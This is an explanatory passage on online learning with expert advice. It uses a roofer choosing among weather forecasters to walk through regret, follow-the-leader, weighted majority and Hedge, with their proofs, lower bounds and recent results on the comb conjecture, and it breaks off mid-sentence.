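# Learning whom to trust from feedback: weighted majority, Hedge and their limits

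## What does it mean to learn whom to trust?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning and game theory. A decision maker repeatedly hears advice from several sources without knowing beforehand which are good, finds out each time how the advice turned out, and must use that record to decide how much influence each source deserves. Mathematicians have worked on versions of the problem since the 1950s. The best-known solutions, the weighted majority algorithm and its successor Hedge, provably do nearly as well over time as the best source.

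A roofer decides every morning whether to strip a roof. If she strips it and it rains, she pays for the damage, and if she stays at home on a dry day, she loses a day's work. She can check five forecasts: two from television meteorologists, one from the retired pilot next door and two from AI weather models. The meteorologists have degrees and the models have impressive websites, but she doesn't know how often any of the five is right. She can keep a notebook of what each one forecasts and whether it rains.

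### The game, round by round

The theory makes a game out of that notebook. There are N experts, and the game runs for T rounds, a round being one cycle of hearing advice, deciding and learning the outcome. "Expert" is a technical term here and no compliment. It covers any source of advice, however bad, so the pilot is an expert, and so is a slip of paper that reads "rain" every day. Each round goes like this:

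1. Every expert gives advice.
2. The decision maker (the literature says "the learner") acts on it. She gives each expert a weight, which is that expert's current share of influence, and the weights add up to 1.
3. The outcome comes in and settles a loss for each expert, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the advice turned out. A forecast of "dry" on a wet day costs 1, a correct forecast costs 0, and a forecast of "fifty-fifty" might cost 0.5 whatever happens.
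4. The learner takes her own loss, looks at everybody else's, and sets new weights for the next round.

Someone who spreads money over several funds can use the weights as the fraction to put in each. A roofer deciding whether to climb a ladder can't divide her decision, so she would pick one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and follow that expert's advice. Her expected loss is then the weighted average of the experts' losses. If being wrong has a loss of 1 and being right a loss of 0, and only the expert with weight 0.6 was right, her expected loss is 0.4.

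In this version of the game she has full feedback, meaning that by evening she knows whether it rained and therefore how all five forecasts did, including the ones she ignored. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) contrasts investing, where the next day's prices show how every stock did, with medicine, where a doctor sees only what the chosen treatment did. This more limited information is called bandit feedback.

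As Seldin points out, if the learner only chooses which expert to follow, her strategy depends on the experts' losses and not on the content of their advice. The roofer doesn't need to know any meteorology, and she can treat an AI model whose workings nobody understands exactly as she treats the pilot.

### Regret

The learner's score is her regret: her own total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight, who is the one expert with the smallest total over all T rounds. If pₜ(i) is the weight of expert i in round t and ℓₜ(i) is that expert's loss, then

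Regret = Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) · ℓₜ(i) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

Suppose that after a year the best of the five forecasters has been wrong on 40 days and the roofer on 55. Her regret is the difference, 15. She could not have known in January whom to back, because one can know the best fixed choice only after seeing all the data, as Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) note in *Online Learning*. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) explains that a learner without regret cannot think that, had she known how things would go, she would have done one particular thing every time.

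Success depends on how fast regret grows. If it grows in proportion to T, by another 15 every year, the roofer is no better at choosing forecasters than when she started. If it grows more slowly than T, her regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run her average loss is no worse than the best expert's. Researchers call a rule with this property "no-regret", a slightly misleading name because total regret may keep growing for ever.

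The learner is measured against the best expert because perfection can be out of reach however skilled she is. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) starts with a choice between two actions, one right and one wrong in each round. Tossing a coin gives T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds, and no rule does better in the worst case, since the right answers may themselves be coin tosses. Comparing the learner with someone who switches each round to whichever expert will be right can set the same impossible standard, because that person never errs when two experts always disagree. The average expert is too easy a standard, since a learner who draws from all experts with equal probability matches it on average.

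The single best expert is a benchmark that lies between these. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, motivates it with statistics. If the data came from one fixed probability distribution, one fixed prediction would be optimal, so it would be natural to measure how much worse the learner does than that prediction. He then drops the assumption of a fixed distribution but keeps the comparison. He concedes that a fixed competitor is less clearly the right one when the data can be anything, and that the learner can also compete with a changing sequence of competitors.

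Regret compares the learner with the best expert in hindsight, who may only have been lucky. Seldin considers a game in which every expert's loss is a coin toss. Over T rounds, any learner expects to lose T/2, and so does any expert chosen beforehand, but the best expert in hindsight is the luckiest of N. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest will typically finish with about 476 losses to the learner's 500, so her regret is 24 against an expert with no skill. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good decisions. If all five forecasters are wrong half the time, the roofer can have zero regret and still go out of business.

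### No assumption about the advisors

A statistician in the roofer's place would probably assume that each forecaster has some fixed chance of being right, estimate that chance from the notebook and follow the forecaster with the highest estimate. The expert-advice setting assumes no probability model of the weather or the forecasters, and any guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of losses. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) lets the outcomes come from a Nature that may be deterministic, random or "a clever and deceitful Adversary". Hazan allows an adversary to set the experts' losses to mislead the learner.

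Assuming an adversary is useful even when nothing is working against the learner, as with the weather. A bound that holds against an opponent who sets the losses to hurt the learner also holds in milder cases, such as a forecaster who is good in summer and useless in winter, or an AI model whose vendor quietly replaces it with a cheaper one in March. It also covers real opponents, such as Seldin's example of spammers, who keep changing their messages to get past the filter. Estimation alone cannot work against such an opponent because, as Orabona explains, once the learner acts on an estimate, the adversary can change how the data are generated.

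The "no assumption" claim still depends on several conditions. Losses must have a fixed upper limit. Otherwise, as Hazan explains, an adversary could make the first loss huge and each later one smaller, and the learner would never recover from round one. The learner must also be able to measure the loss, which is easy for rain forecasts and much harder for career advice. In each round, the adversary may know the learner's weights but must set the losses before she makes her random draw.

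In the classical model, an action affects only the payoff of its own round (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). The model therefore excludes a roofer whose firm goes under after one bad morning. A subtler problem arises if a forecaster grows careless once she trusts him. Regret can still be calculated from the losses that occurred, but it no longer measures how she would have fared by following someone else from the start.

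### Two obvious rules that fail

The most natural way to use a notebook is to follow whoever has the best record so far. This rule, called follow-the-leader, can fail almost completely against an adversary. Hartline and Orabona both show this with alternating losses. In a version with two forecasters, A and B, a roofer starts with A because their totals are tied.

| Round | Leader she follows | A's loss | B's loss | Her loss | Totals afterwards (A, B) |
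|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (tie) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5, 2 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5, 2 |

From round 2 on, whoever leads at the start of a round is wrong in that round. After 100 rounds, A has lost 49.5, B has lost 50 and the roofer has lost 99.5. Her regret is 50 and grows by about half a point per round.

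The rule does badly because it keeps switching between A and B. Only half a point ever separates them, yet the rule relies entirely on whichever is ahead. A lemma of the statistician James Hannan shows that if the roofer could see each round's losses before picking the leader, she would do at least as well as the best expert in hindsight. In the table, she would lose nothing. Her extra loss therefore comes entirely from choosing one round late, which hurts only if the leader keeps changing.

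In a game described by Orabona, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and her loss is the square of her error. The leader is the average of all past numbers, which by round t can move only by an amount of the order of 1/t. A learner who follows it has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T against any adversary. According to Hartline, follow-the-leader is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The roofer's instinct is therefore reasonable when conditions are stable.

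Any other rule that picks one expert without randomness has the same weakness, because an adversary who knows the rule can work out whom the learner will follow and make that expert wrong. Hazan shows this with two experts. In the roofer's case, one always forecasts rain, the other always forecasts a dry day, and the adversary makes the weather the opposite of what she will decide. She is wrong on all T days, but exactly one expert is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong at most T/2 times. The learner therefore needs the random draw, because the adversary can know the weights but not the draw's outcome.

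The opposite policy is to trust everybody equally and never update. This stops the jumping, but the roofer learns nothing. Suppose one of eleven forecasters is never wrong, the other ten toss coins, and she goes with the majority. She will be wrong on about 38 percent of days, and this won't improve over the years. If the ten all copy their forecast from the same useless source, she will be wrong on 50 percent of days. Two weeks of entries in the notebook would almost certainly have been enough to identify the perfect forecaster. Equal weights can do well when advisors are about equally competent and make their mistakes independently, but the roofer has no grounds for assuming either.

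The learner needs weights that follow the experts' records, but not so quickly that an adversary can steer them. Weighted majority and Hedge multiply an expert's weight by a factor that shrinks it after each loss. The learner chooses a number, called the learning rate η in Hedge, that sets how sharply the weight shrinks.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of regret predates the learning problem. By Orabona's account, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for a single decision under uncertainty. The name apparently came from the mathematician John Milnor, and Savage disliked the word, which seemed to him "charged with emotion". Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957 and gave a randomised rule whose average regret goes to zero. Researchers still call any rule that achieves this "Hannan-consistent".

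David Blackwell had published a more general tool the year before. His approachability theorem covers games whose payoff is a list of numbers and gives a condition under which a player can steer the average list into a chosen region. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) shows that a no-regret rule follows when the list holds the learner's regret against each expert and the region is all lists with no entry above zero.

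In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover solved the case of two experts. He showed that, for large T, the best possible rule has a worst-case regret over T rounds close to √(T/2π), or about 13 in 1,000 rounds, and he described a rule that attains it. Methods for any number of experts came much later, from Volodya Vovk in 1990 and from Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, whose journal paper on weighted majority appeared in 1994. Littlestone and Warmuth showed that if a rule cuts the weight of each expert who errs, its bound on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Vovk's method gave similar guarantees for a broad family of loss functions. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire then introduced Hedge, which handles graded losses, in papers of 1995 and 1997. They also turned it into AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak prediction rules into a strong one.

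Those algorithms are good but not exactly optimal, and the exact solution of the game is still an open question. For some years, the leading conjecture was that the adversary's best play is to rank the experts by their record so far, then toss a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones gain. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, report that this strategy is optimal for up to four experts but not for five or more. They also prove that with six or more experts, no single pattern of this kind, applied by rank in every round, is optimal.

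## How do weighted majority and Hedge work, and why do their guarantees hold?

Weighted majority is easiest to understand through an older, stricter rule, the halving algorithm, which works if one expert never errs. Suppose the roofer knows that one of her forecasters is never wrong, but not which one. Each morning she follows the majority of the forecasters still on her list, and each evening she crosses off those who were wrong that day.

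Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the forecasters still on her list were wrong too, so the list shrinks to half its length or less. The perfect forecaster always stays on it. A list of N names can halve at most log₂ N times before one name is left, so she makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however many years she works. That is at most two mistakes with five forecasters, nine with a thousand, and nineteen with a million. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, credit Barzdin and Freivalds with earlier work on schemes of this kind, published in the 1970s.

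If even the best forecaster sometimes errs, the roofer eventually crosses out everybody. She could then restore the full list and start again. Each list empties only after the best forecaster errs, so if that forecaster errs ten times, she restarts at most ten times. With 1,000 forecasters, she could make up to ten mistakes on each of the ten lists that empty and nine on the last, for a total of 109. At each restart, she would also forget everything she had learned, including which forecasters had been wrong once and which had been wrong every time.

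### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth replaced the crossing-out with a penalty. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the learner adds up the weights of the experts on each side of the question and follows the side with the larger total. If the totals are equal, she may follow either.
3. When the outcome comes in, she multiplies the weight of every expert that erred by a fixed penalty factor β, a number between 0 and 1. The other weights stay as they are.

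Dividing each weight by the total gives shares that add up to 1. If β is 0, a single mistake reduces an expert's weight to 0, and the rule is the halving algorithm. The closer β is to 1, the smaller the penalty for each mistake.

Suppose the rule is run on five experts, A to E, with β = 1/2. The table shows each expert's weight at the start of the round.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Experts that err | Weight on the wrong side | Weight on the right side | Weighted majority | Simple majority |
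|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B, C, D | 3 | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | D, E | 1.5 | 2 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | C, D, E | 1.25 | 1.5 | right | wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | B, C, D, E | 1.125 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | B, C, E | 0.5 | 1.0625 | right | wrong |
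| After 5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | | | | | |

Weighted majority makes two mistakes, compared with four for a simple majority. In round 3, for instance, three of the five experts (C, D and E) are wrong, but they have already lost so much weight that A and B outvote them.

Round 4 shows the drawback of a mild penalty. A has a perfect record and every other expert has erred at least once, yet together the others still outweigh A by 1.125 to 1. The halving algorithm would have eliminated everyone but A by then. It would have made one or two mistakes in the five rounds, depending on how the learner broke a tie between A and E in round 2. But if A errs in round 6 while B is right, halving has no experts left, whereas under weighted majority A's weight drops to 0.5, which is still four times B's. As Littlestone and Warmuth explain, a β below 1 lets the learner shift weight toward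 the right experts, and a β above 0 lets her reverse any step that turns out to be wrong, though she then takes longer to settle on the right experts.

In Littlestone and Warmuth's basic version, the learner changes the weights only after rounds in which her own prediction was wrong. On the same five rounds, this version makes three mistakes, in rounds 1, 3 and 4, because D and E keep their weight after being wrong in round 2. Littlestone and Warmuth prove the same bound on mistakes for both versions.

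### Why the mistake bound holds

Let m be the number of mistakes made by the best expert in hindsight and M the number made by the learner. The proof bounds the total weight of all the experts from above and below. Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* gives a short version for β = 1/2.

The total weight starts at N. When the learner errs, the experts on the wrong side hold at least half of the total, because she followed the heavier side. Their weight halves, so the total falls by at least a quarter. Rounds in which she is right never raise the total. After M mistakes, it is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M.

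The best expert has erred m times and so has a weight of (1/2)^m. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, which gives

(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for M gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N)

That is the whole proof. If the learner errs often, the total weight must be tiny, and if the best expert errs rarely, it can't be. For any other β between 0 and 1, each mistake by the learner multiplies the total by at most (1 + β)/2, and the same argument gives

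M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β))

In the table, the two mistakes cut the total weight from 5 to 3.5 and from 2.125 to 1.5625, a little more than a quarter each time.

The bound holds without assumptions about the experts because the proof relies only on the learner cutting the weight of those who were wrong.

The bound is not very useful over a short run. In the five-expert example, m is 0 and N is 5, so M is at most 5. Any rule makes at most five mistakes in five rounds. But if expert A stays perfect, the learner never makes more than five mistakes, even over 50 years.

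Useless experts raise the mistake bound only slightly, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. Adding 990 useless experts to a pool of ten raises it by 2.41 × log₂ 100, or about 16 mistakes, and this increase does not grow over the years. Having several good experts lowers the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if k of the experts each make at most m mistakes, N/k can replace N, because the total weight is then at least k times (1/2)^m.

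### The factor of two, and how a random draw removes it

The multiplier on m is a bigger problem. If the best of the roofer's five forecasters is wrong on 40 days in a year, she could make up to about 102 mistakes under the bound. A milder penalty doesn't help much, because as β approaches 1, the multiplier on m falls only from 2.41 towards 2, while the multiplier on ln N grows without limit.

No deterministic rule, meaning one that always makes the same choice given the same record, can guarantee a multiplier below 2. Hazan derives this from the game in the previous section, where the adversary made the roofer wrong every day but the better of two forecasters wrong at most half the time. If the best forecaster is wrong a quarter of the time, a guarantee of 2m mistakes allows the roofer to be wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

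A mistake by weighted majority reduces the total weight least when the weight is almost evenly split. If 51 percent of the weight is on the wrong side, the learner makes a full mistake, but only that 51 percent is penalised. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version removes this mismatch by following one expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights, so the probability of a mistake equals the share of weight on the wrong side. With a near-even split, the learner has about an even chance of being right. Blum writes that the randomised approach "dilutes the worst case".

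The proof changes very little. Let Fₜ be the share of the total weight on the wrong side in round t, which is also the learner's probability of erring. Once she has applied the penalty, the total is 1 − (1 − β)Fₜ times what it was. Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this factor is at most e^(−(1−β)Fₜ). Multiplying the factors of all the rounds, and writing M now for her expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of the Fₜ, gives

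β^m ≤ N × e^(−(1−β)M)

and therefore

M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β)

The table compares the two bounds. The figures in brackets are for the roofer with N = 5 and m = 40.

| Penalty factor β | Following the heavier side | Drawing an expert at random (expected mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41m + 3.48 ln N (102) | 1.39m + 2 ln N (59) |
| 0.75 | 2.15m + 7.49 ln N (98) | 1.15m + 4 ln N (52) |
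| 0.9 | 2.05m + 19.5 ln N (114) | 1.05m + 10 ln N (58) |

With a random draw, the learner can bring the multiplier on m as close to 1 as she likes by accepting a larger multiplier on ln N. She therefore has to match β to the length of the game, because a mild penalty helps only when the best expert makes enough mistakes for the m term to matter. The bounds in the last column can also be improved. Littlestone and Warmuth report that Vovk found a different way of computing the probabilities whose bound is exactly half the deterministic one, or 1.20m + 1.74 ln N at β = 1/2.

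Randomising can increase the expected number of mistakes on some sequences. In the five-expert example with β = 1/2, a learner who draws at random expects 2.33 mistakes, slightly more than the two she makes by following the heavier side. But randomising protects her against sequences designed to exploit a predictable rule.

As before, the outcome of a round must not depend on that round's draw, though it may depend on her earlier decisions. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that if the outcomes don't depend on her draws at all, as with the weather, she could draw a single random number on the first day and reuse it every day without changing her expected number of mistakes. But her actual number of mistakes would then depend on that one draw. To show that it is unlikely to be far above the expected number, they need a stronger condition, which she can meet by drawing a new number every round.

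Drawing an expert also saves some work because, as Blum notes, the learner needs only that expert's advice to make her decision. The roofer could check one forecast in the morning, but by the evening she still needs all five to update the weights.

### Hedge

Weighted majority handles advice that is either right or wrong, but much advice is better or worse by degrees, such as a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, a share tip that gains 2 percent or a route that turns out ten minutes slower than another. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced Hedge for such cases in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Their example is a gambler who keeps losing on horses and decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes the same sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well they are doing. He wants to end the season nearly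 as well off as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend.

Hedge gives expert i in round t the weight

pₜ(i) = exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(j))

where Lₜ₋₁(i) is that expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. The learner divides her stake in these proportions, or draws one expert with these probabilities. When the losses come in, she multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales so that the weights again add up to 1. At the start every total is zero and every weight is 1/N.

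If every loss is 0 or 1, Hedge with learning rate η is the randomised weighted majority algorithm with β = e^(−η), so β = 1/2 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.69. Hedge also allows losses between 0 and 1, and smaller losses bring smaller penalties. At that learning rate, an expert who loses 1 keeps half its weight and one who loses 0.5 keeps 71 percent. Freund and Schapire's original version lets the learner multiply an expert's weight by any factor between β^loss and 1 − (1 − β) × loss, so with β = 1/2, an expert who loses 0.5 keeps between 71 and 75 percent.

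Hedge does far better than follow-the-leader on the alternating losses of the previous section, where the roofer's regret reached 50 after 100 rounds. With η = 0.235, which the formula below gives for two experts and 100 rounds, a forecaster with a lead of half a point gets 52.9 percent of the weight instead of all of it. The roofer still favours the wrong forecaster in every round after the first, but only slightly, so her expected loss in each of those rounds is 0.529. Over 100 rounds she loses 52.7 against A's 49.5, so her regret is 3.2.

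### Proof of the regret bound

For any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, Hedge with a fixed learning rate η satisfies

Regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8

The proof again follows the total weight, this time before rescaling: Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−η Lₜ(i)), which starts at W₀ = N.

1. In round t, expert i holds the share pₜ(i) of the total and has that share multiplied by exp(−η ℓₜ(i)). The total therefore changes by the factor Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−η ℓₜ(i)).
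2. This factor is the average of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of an expert drawn with the current weights. The average of X itself is the learner's expected loss in that round, which we can call hₜ.
3. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, applies to any random quantity X between 0 and 1 with average h. It gives an upper limit of exp(−ηh + η²/8) for the average of exp(−ηX).
4. Multiplying the factors of all T rounds gives W_T ≤ N exp(−ηH + η²T/8), where H is the learner's total expected loss.
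5. The best expert's own weight is part of the total, so W_T ≥ exp(−ηL*), where L* is the best expert's total loss.
6. Putting 4 and 5 together and taking logarithms gives −ηL* ≤ ln N − ηH + η²T/8. Moving H and L* to one side and dividing by η yields the bound.

The lemma in step 3 follows from bounding the logarithm of the average of exp(−ηX) as a function of η. At η = 0, this function equals 0 and has slope −h. Its second derivative is the variance of X under weights tilted towards smaller losses, which is at most 1/4 because X stays between 0 and 1. The function is therefore at most −ηh + η²/8. Regret can grow only in rounds where the experts with weight have different losses, since otherwise the variance is zero and the round adds nothing to the bound.

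The two terms of the bound pull η in opposite directions. The term ln N/η is the cost of learning too slowly: with a small η the learner takes long to shift weight away from bad experts. The term ηT/8 is the cost of overreacting, since with a large η she chases every fluctuation, as follow-the-leader does. As one term grows with η and the other shrinks, their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

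η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives Regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound is 0.136. Each of the bound's two terms is then about 17, so the regret is at most about 34. At this rate, an expert that loses a full point keeps 87 percent of its weight, and its weight falls to 1 percent of the leader's once it trails by about 34 points.

Older and simpler proofs give weaker guarantees for the same algorithm. They differ from the proof above mainly in the inequality they use at step 3. In the same example, Hazan's proof bounds the regret by 96 with the best η for that bound, Freund and Schapire's original proof by 70, and the proof in Seldin's main text by 68. Seldin leaves the sharper version as an exercise. Freund and Schapire's bound, however, shrinks if the learner knows beforehand that the best expert will do well. If she knows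 that this expert will lose at most 50 points in the 1,000 rounds, she can choose β to keep her regret to at most 17.5.

Freund and Schapire also extended the guarantee to any decision problem whose losses have a fixed upper limit. One of their examples is rock, paper, scissors, with a tie counting as half a loss. If the three experts are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", a player who uses Hedge will in the long run have an average loss of at most half a point per round, even against an opponent who knows how she plays. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound above limits her average loss to 0.523. If the opponent plays paper too often, she will do nearly as well as if she had always played scissors.

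When the advice is a number and the loss is the distance from the truth, the learner can use the weighted average of the experts' numbers instead of picking an expert at random. If the loss function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, the loss of an average is never greater than the average of the losses. Distance and squared distance are both convex, so the regret bound applies to her actual loss, not just her expected loss.

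A learner who draws one expert at random each round can be unlucky in her draws. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, a 2025 paper, gives a bound on her actual regret: with probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than √((T/2) ln N) + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, she can be 95 percent sure that her regret stays below 73. This is about twice the bound of 34 on her expected regret, but it also grows only with the square root of T.

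### How many rounds the learner needs

Dividing the bound by T gives the average regret per round, √(ln N / 2T). To be sure of an average regret of at most ε, the learner therefore needs about

T = ln N / (2ε²)

rounds. The table gives the count for three pool sizes.

| Number of experts | Average regret at most 5% | Average regret at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 461 | 11,513 |
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 34,539 |
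| 1,000,000 | 2,764 | 69,078 |

Going from ten experts to a million multiplies the number of rounds needed by only six, but halving ε quadruples it. A roofer with ten forecasters and one decision a day gets within five percentage points of the best forecaster after about 15 months. To get within one point, she needs more than 31 years.

These figures are for the worst case, where no rule can do substantially better. The learner may need far fewer rounds if one expert is clearly and consistently better than the rest. People also take advice on many decisions that they make much less often than daily. Someone who consults a lawyer or a surgeon five times in their life will never come close to 461 rounds, while software that routes thousands of queries an hour among AI models will reach that number within minutes, provided it can measure the losses as quickly.

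A learner can also do better than these figures by starting with unequal weights. Freund and Schapire allow any starting weights that add up to 1 and describe them as a kind of prior over the experts. If the best expert's starting weight is w, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the bound. Suppose the roofer gives each of her two meteorologists a starting weight of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the pilot and the two AI models. Over 1,000 days, with the learning rate she would have used for equal weights, her regret bound is 22 if a meteorologist proves best and 38 if the pilot or one of the models does. With equal weights it would have been 28 in every case. A wrong first impression therefore raises her bound by ten points, but she can still recover from it as long as she gives nobody a weight of zero.

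### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best learning rate depends on T, and people seldom know in advance how many times they will consult their advisors. A rough guess is good enough for many purposes. If η is twice or half the ideal value, one term of the bound doubles and the other halves, so the total rises by only 25 percent, from 34 to 42 in the running example. An error by a factor of ten raises the bound to 171.

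The doubling trick, which Seldin sets as an exercise, is one way to avoid guessing T. The learner divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each period she resets all the weights and runs Hedge with the learning rate that suits that period's length. The bounds for the periods add up to at most 3.41 times what she could have guaranteed had she known T, or 2.41 times if the game ends exactly when a period does. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the larger bound is 116. Much of the excess arises because she discards her record at each restart, even at round 512, when she knows a great deal about her experts.

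A better solution is to let the learning rate fall as the game goes on. In round t the learner uses

ηₜ = 2√(ln N / t)

and recalculates every weight from the experts' total losses with the new rate, instead of multiplying the old weights. Early on, when there is little evidence, each point of loss moves the weights a lot, and later it moves them less. With ten experts the rate is 0.30 in round 100 and 0.096 in round 1,000. Seldin gives the regret as at most √(T ln N) for every T, which is 48 in the running example. That is 1.41 times the bound for a known T, so to guarantee the same average regret, she needs twice as many rounds: 922 instead of 461 for 5 percent, and about 23,000 instead of 11,500 for 1 percent.

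*From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on combining economic forecasting models, uses this falling rate under the name "decreasing Hedge". It also analyses the milder case in which each model has a steady expected loss. There, a worse model's total loss exceeds the best model's by at least half the expected gap, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of rounds grows.

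## How close to the best expert can any rule get?

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, Hedge keeps the learner's expected regret to at most about 34. No other rule can do very much better in the worst case, because some experts will be lucky, and the learner can't know beforehand which ones.

### Experts who toss coins

In Seldin's game of coin-tossing experts, the learner expects to lose T/2 whatever rule she uses, and so does every single expert. An expert's total has a standard deviation of √T/2, or about 16 points in 1,000 rounds. When N is large, the luckiest of N independent forecasters lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average, so the best expert in hindsight beats her by about

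√T/2 × √(2 ln N) = √((T/2) ln N)

which is exactly Hedge's bound. The figure is an average over all the sequences the coins can produce, so for every rule there is at least one sequence with at least this much regret. More memory or computing power won't help her, since past tosses carry no information about the next one.

The two bounds converge only as N and T both grow large. The luckiest of ten forecasters lies 1.54 standard deviations below the average, not √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15, so ten coin-tossing experts force a regret of only 24 over 1,000 rounds. The ratio of this lower bound to Hedge's bound is 72 percent for ten experts, 87 percent for a thousand and 93 percent for a million. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, proved a version of the lower bound for any T ≥ 7 and any N up to e^(T/3), with the right constant in the limit. The direct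 calculation is better for small pools, because their formula gives a negative bound with ten experts and 1,000 rounds.

### The worst an adversary can do

In Cover's solution of the two-expert game, the adversary tosses a single coin each round to decide which expert is right. This forces more regret than tossing a separate coin for each expert. With separate coins, the experts are both right or both wrong in about half of the rounds, and those rounds don't widen the gap between the learner and the best expert. Over 1,000 rounds, using a single coin raises the regret from about 9 to about 13.

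Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, showed what an optimal adversary does in general. It gives all experts the same chance of being right in each round, so the learner's choices make no difference, and her regret is the best expert's lead over the average expert. While one expert leads alone, this lead stays the same on average, because the leader and the average expert gain points at the same rate. The lead grows when two experts tie for first place and exactly one of them is right, because the top score then rises by a full point and the average by half a point. The adversary therefore tries to create as many ties at the top as possible. Two experts who always disagree will tie about 25 times in 1,000 rounds, and at half a point per tie this gives Cover's regret of about 13.

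For two and three experts, the learner's best reply is to follow each expert with the probability that the expert would finish first if the adversary kept playing this way. In a two-expert game that ends with probability 0.1 percent after each round, and so lasts about 1,000 rounds on average, she should follow an expert who is 5 points behind 40 percent of the time and one who is 20 points behind 20 percent of the time.

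Hedge doesn't play this way, and with few experts its worst-case regret is higher as a result. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, proved that its worst-case regret in long games is already √((T/2) ln N) with two experts. Their adversary first makes the two experts right in turn for most of the game. Hedge always has slightly too much weight on the expert who was right last, which adds about ηT/8 to the learner's regret in total. Then one expert is right in every remaining round, and the regret grows by about another (ln 2)/η while Hedge shifts its weight to that expert. These are the two terms of Hedge's upper bound, so the learner's regret matches the bound. A learning rate that falls over time doesn't help when the number of experts is even, and no schedule of rates can reduce the worst case by more than about a third.

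The table gives approximate regrets over 1,000 rounds. The third column comes from the exact constants for two to five experts in Calder and Drenska's October paper.

| Experts | Independent coin tosses | Best adversary against the best rule | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 24.3 | unknown | 33.9 |

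### The comb conjecture

The natural guess for larger pools was the "comb", the strategy from the first section in which a coin toss decides whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts are right. The leader and the runner-up are always in opposite groups, so every tie for first place adds to the regret. Gravin and colleagues arrived at the comb after solving small games by computer, and conjectured that it is optimal in long games for any number of experts. They had solved the case of three experts, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang proved the conjecture for four in 2020.

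By then, numerical experiments had already suggested that it fails for five. In September 2026 two groups independently solved the five-expert game: Calder and Drenska in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*. Both use a method from Drenska and Robert Kohn. As the game gets longer, each round matters less, and the regret when both players play optimally approaches the solution of a partial differential equation, which also gives their best strategies.

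With five experts, the best pattern puts the first and third in one team and the second, fourth and fifth in the other. It differs from the comb only in which team the last-place expert joins. The comb is equally good only when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. These papers treat a game that stops at a random time. Calder and Drenska (2026) obtained the same answer for a known number of rounds in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*.

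To prove that no pattern works in every position with six or more experts, Calder and Drenska eliminate the candidates in three steps:

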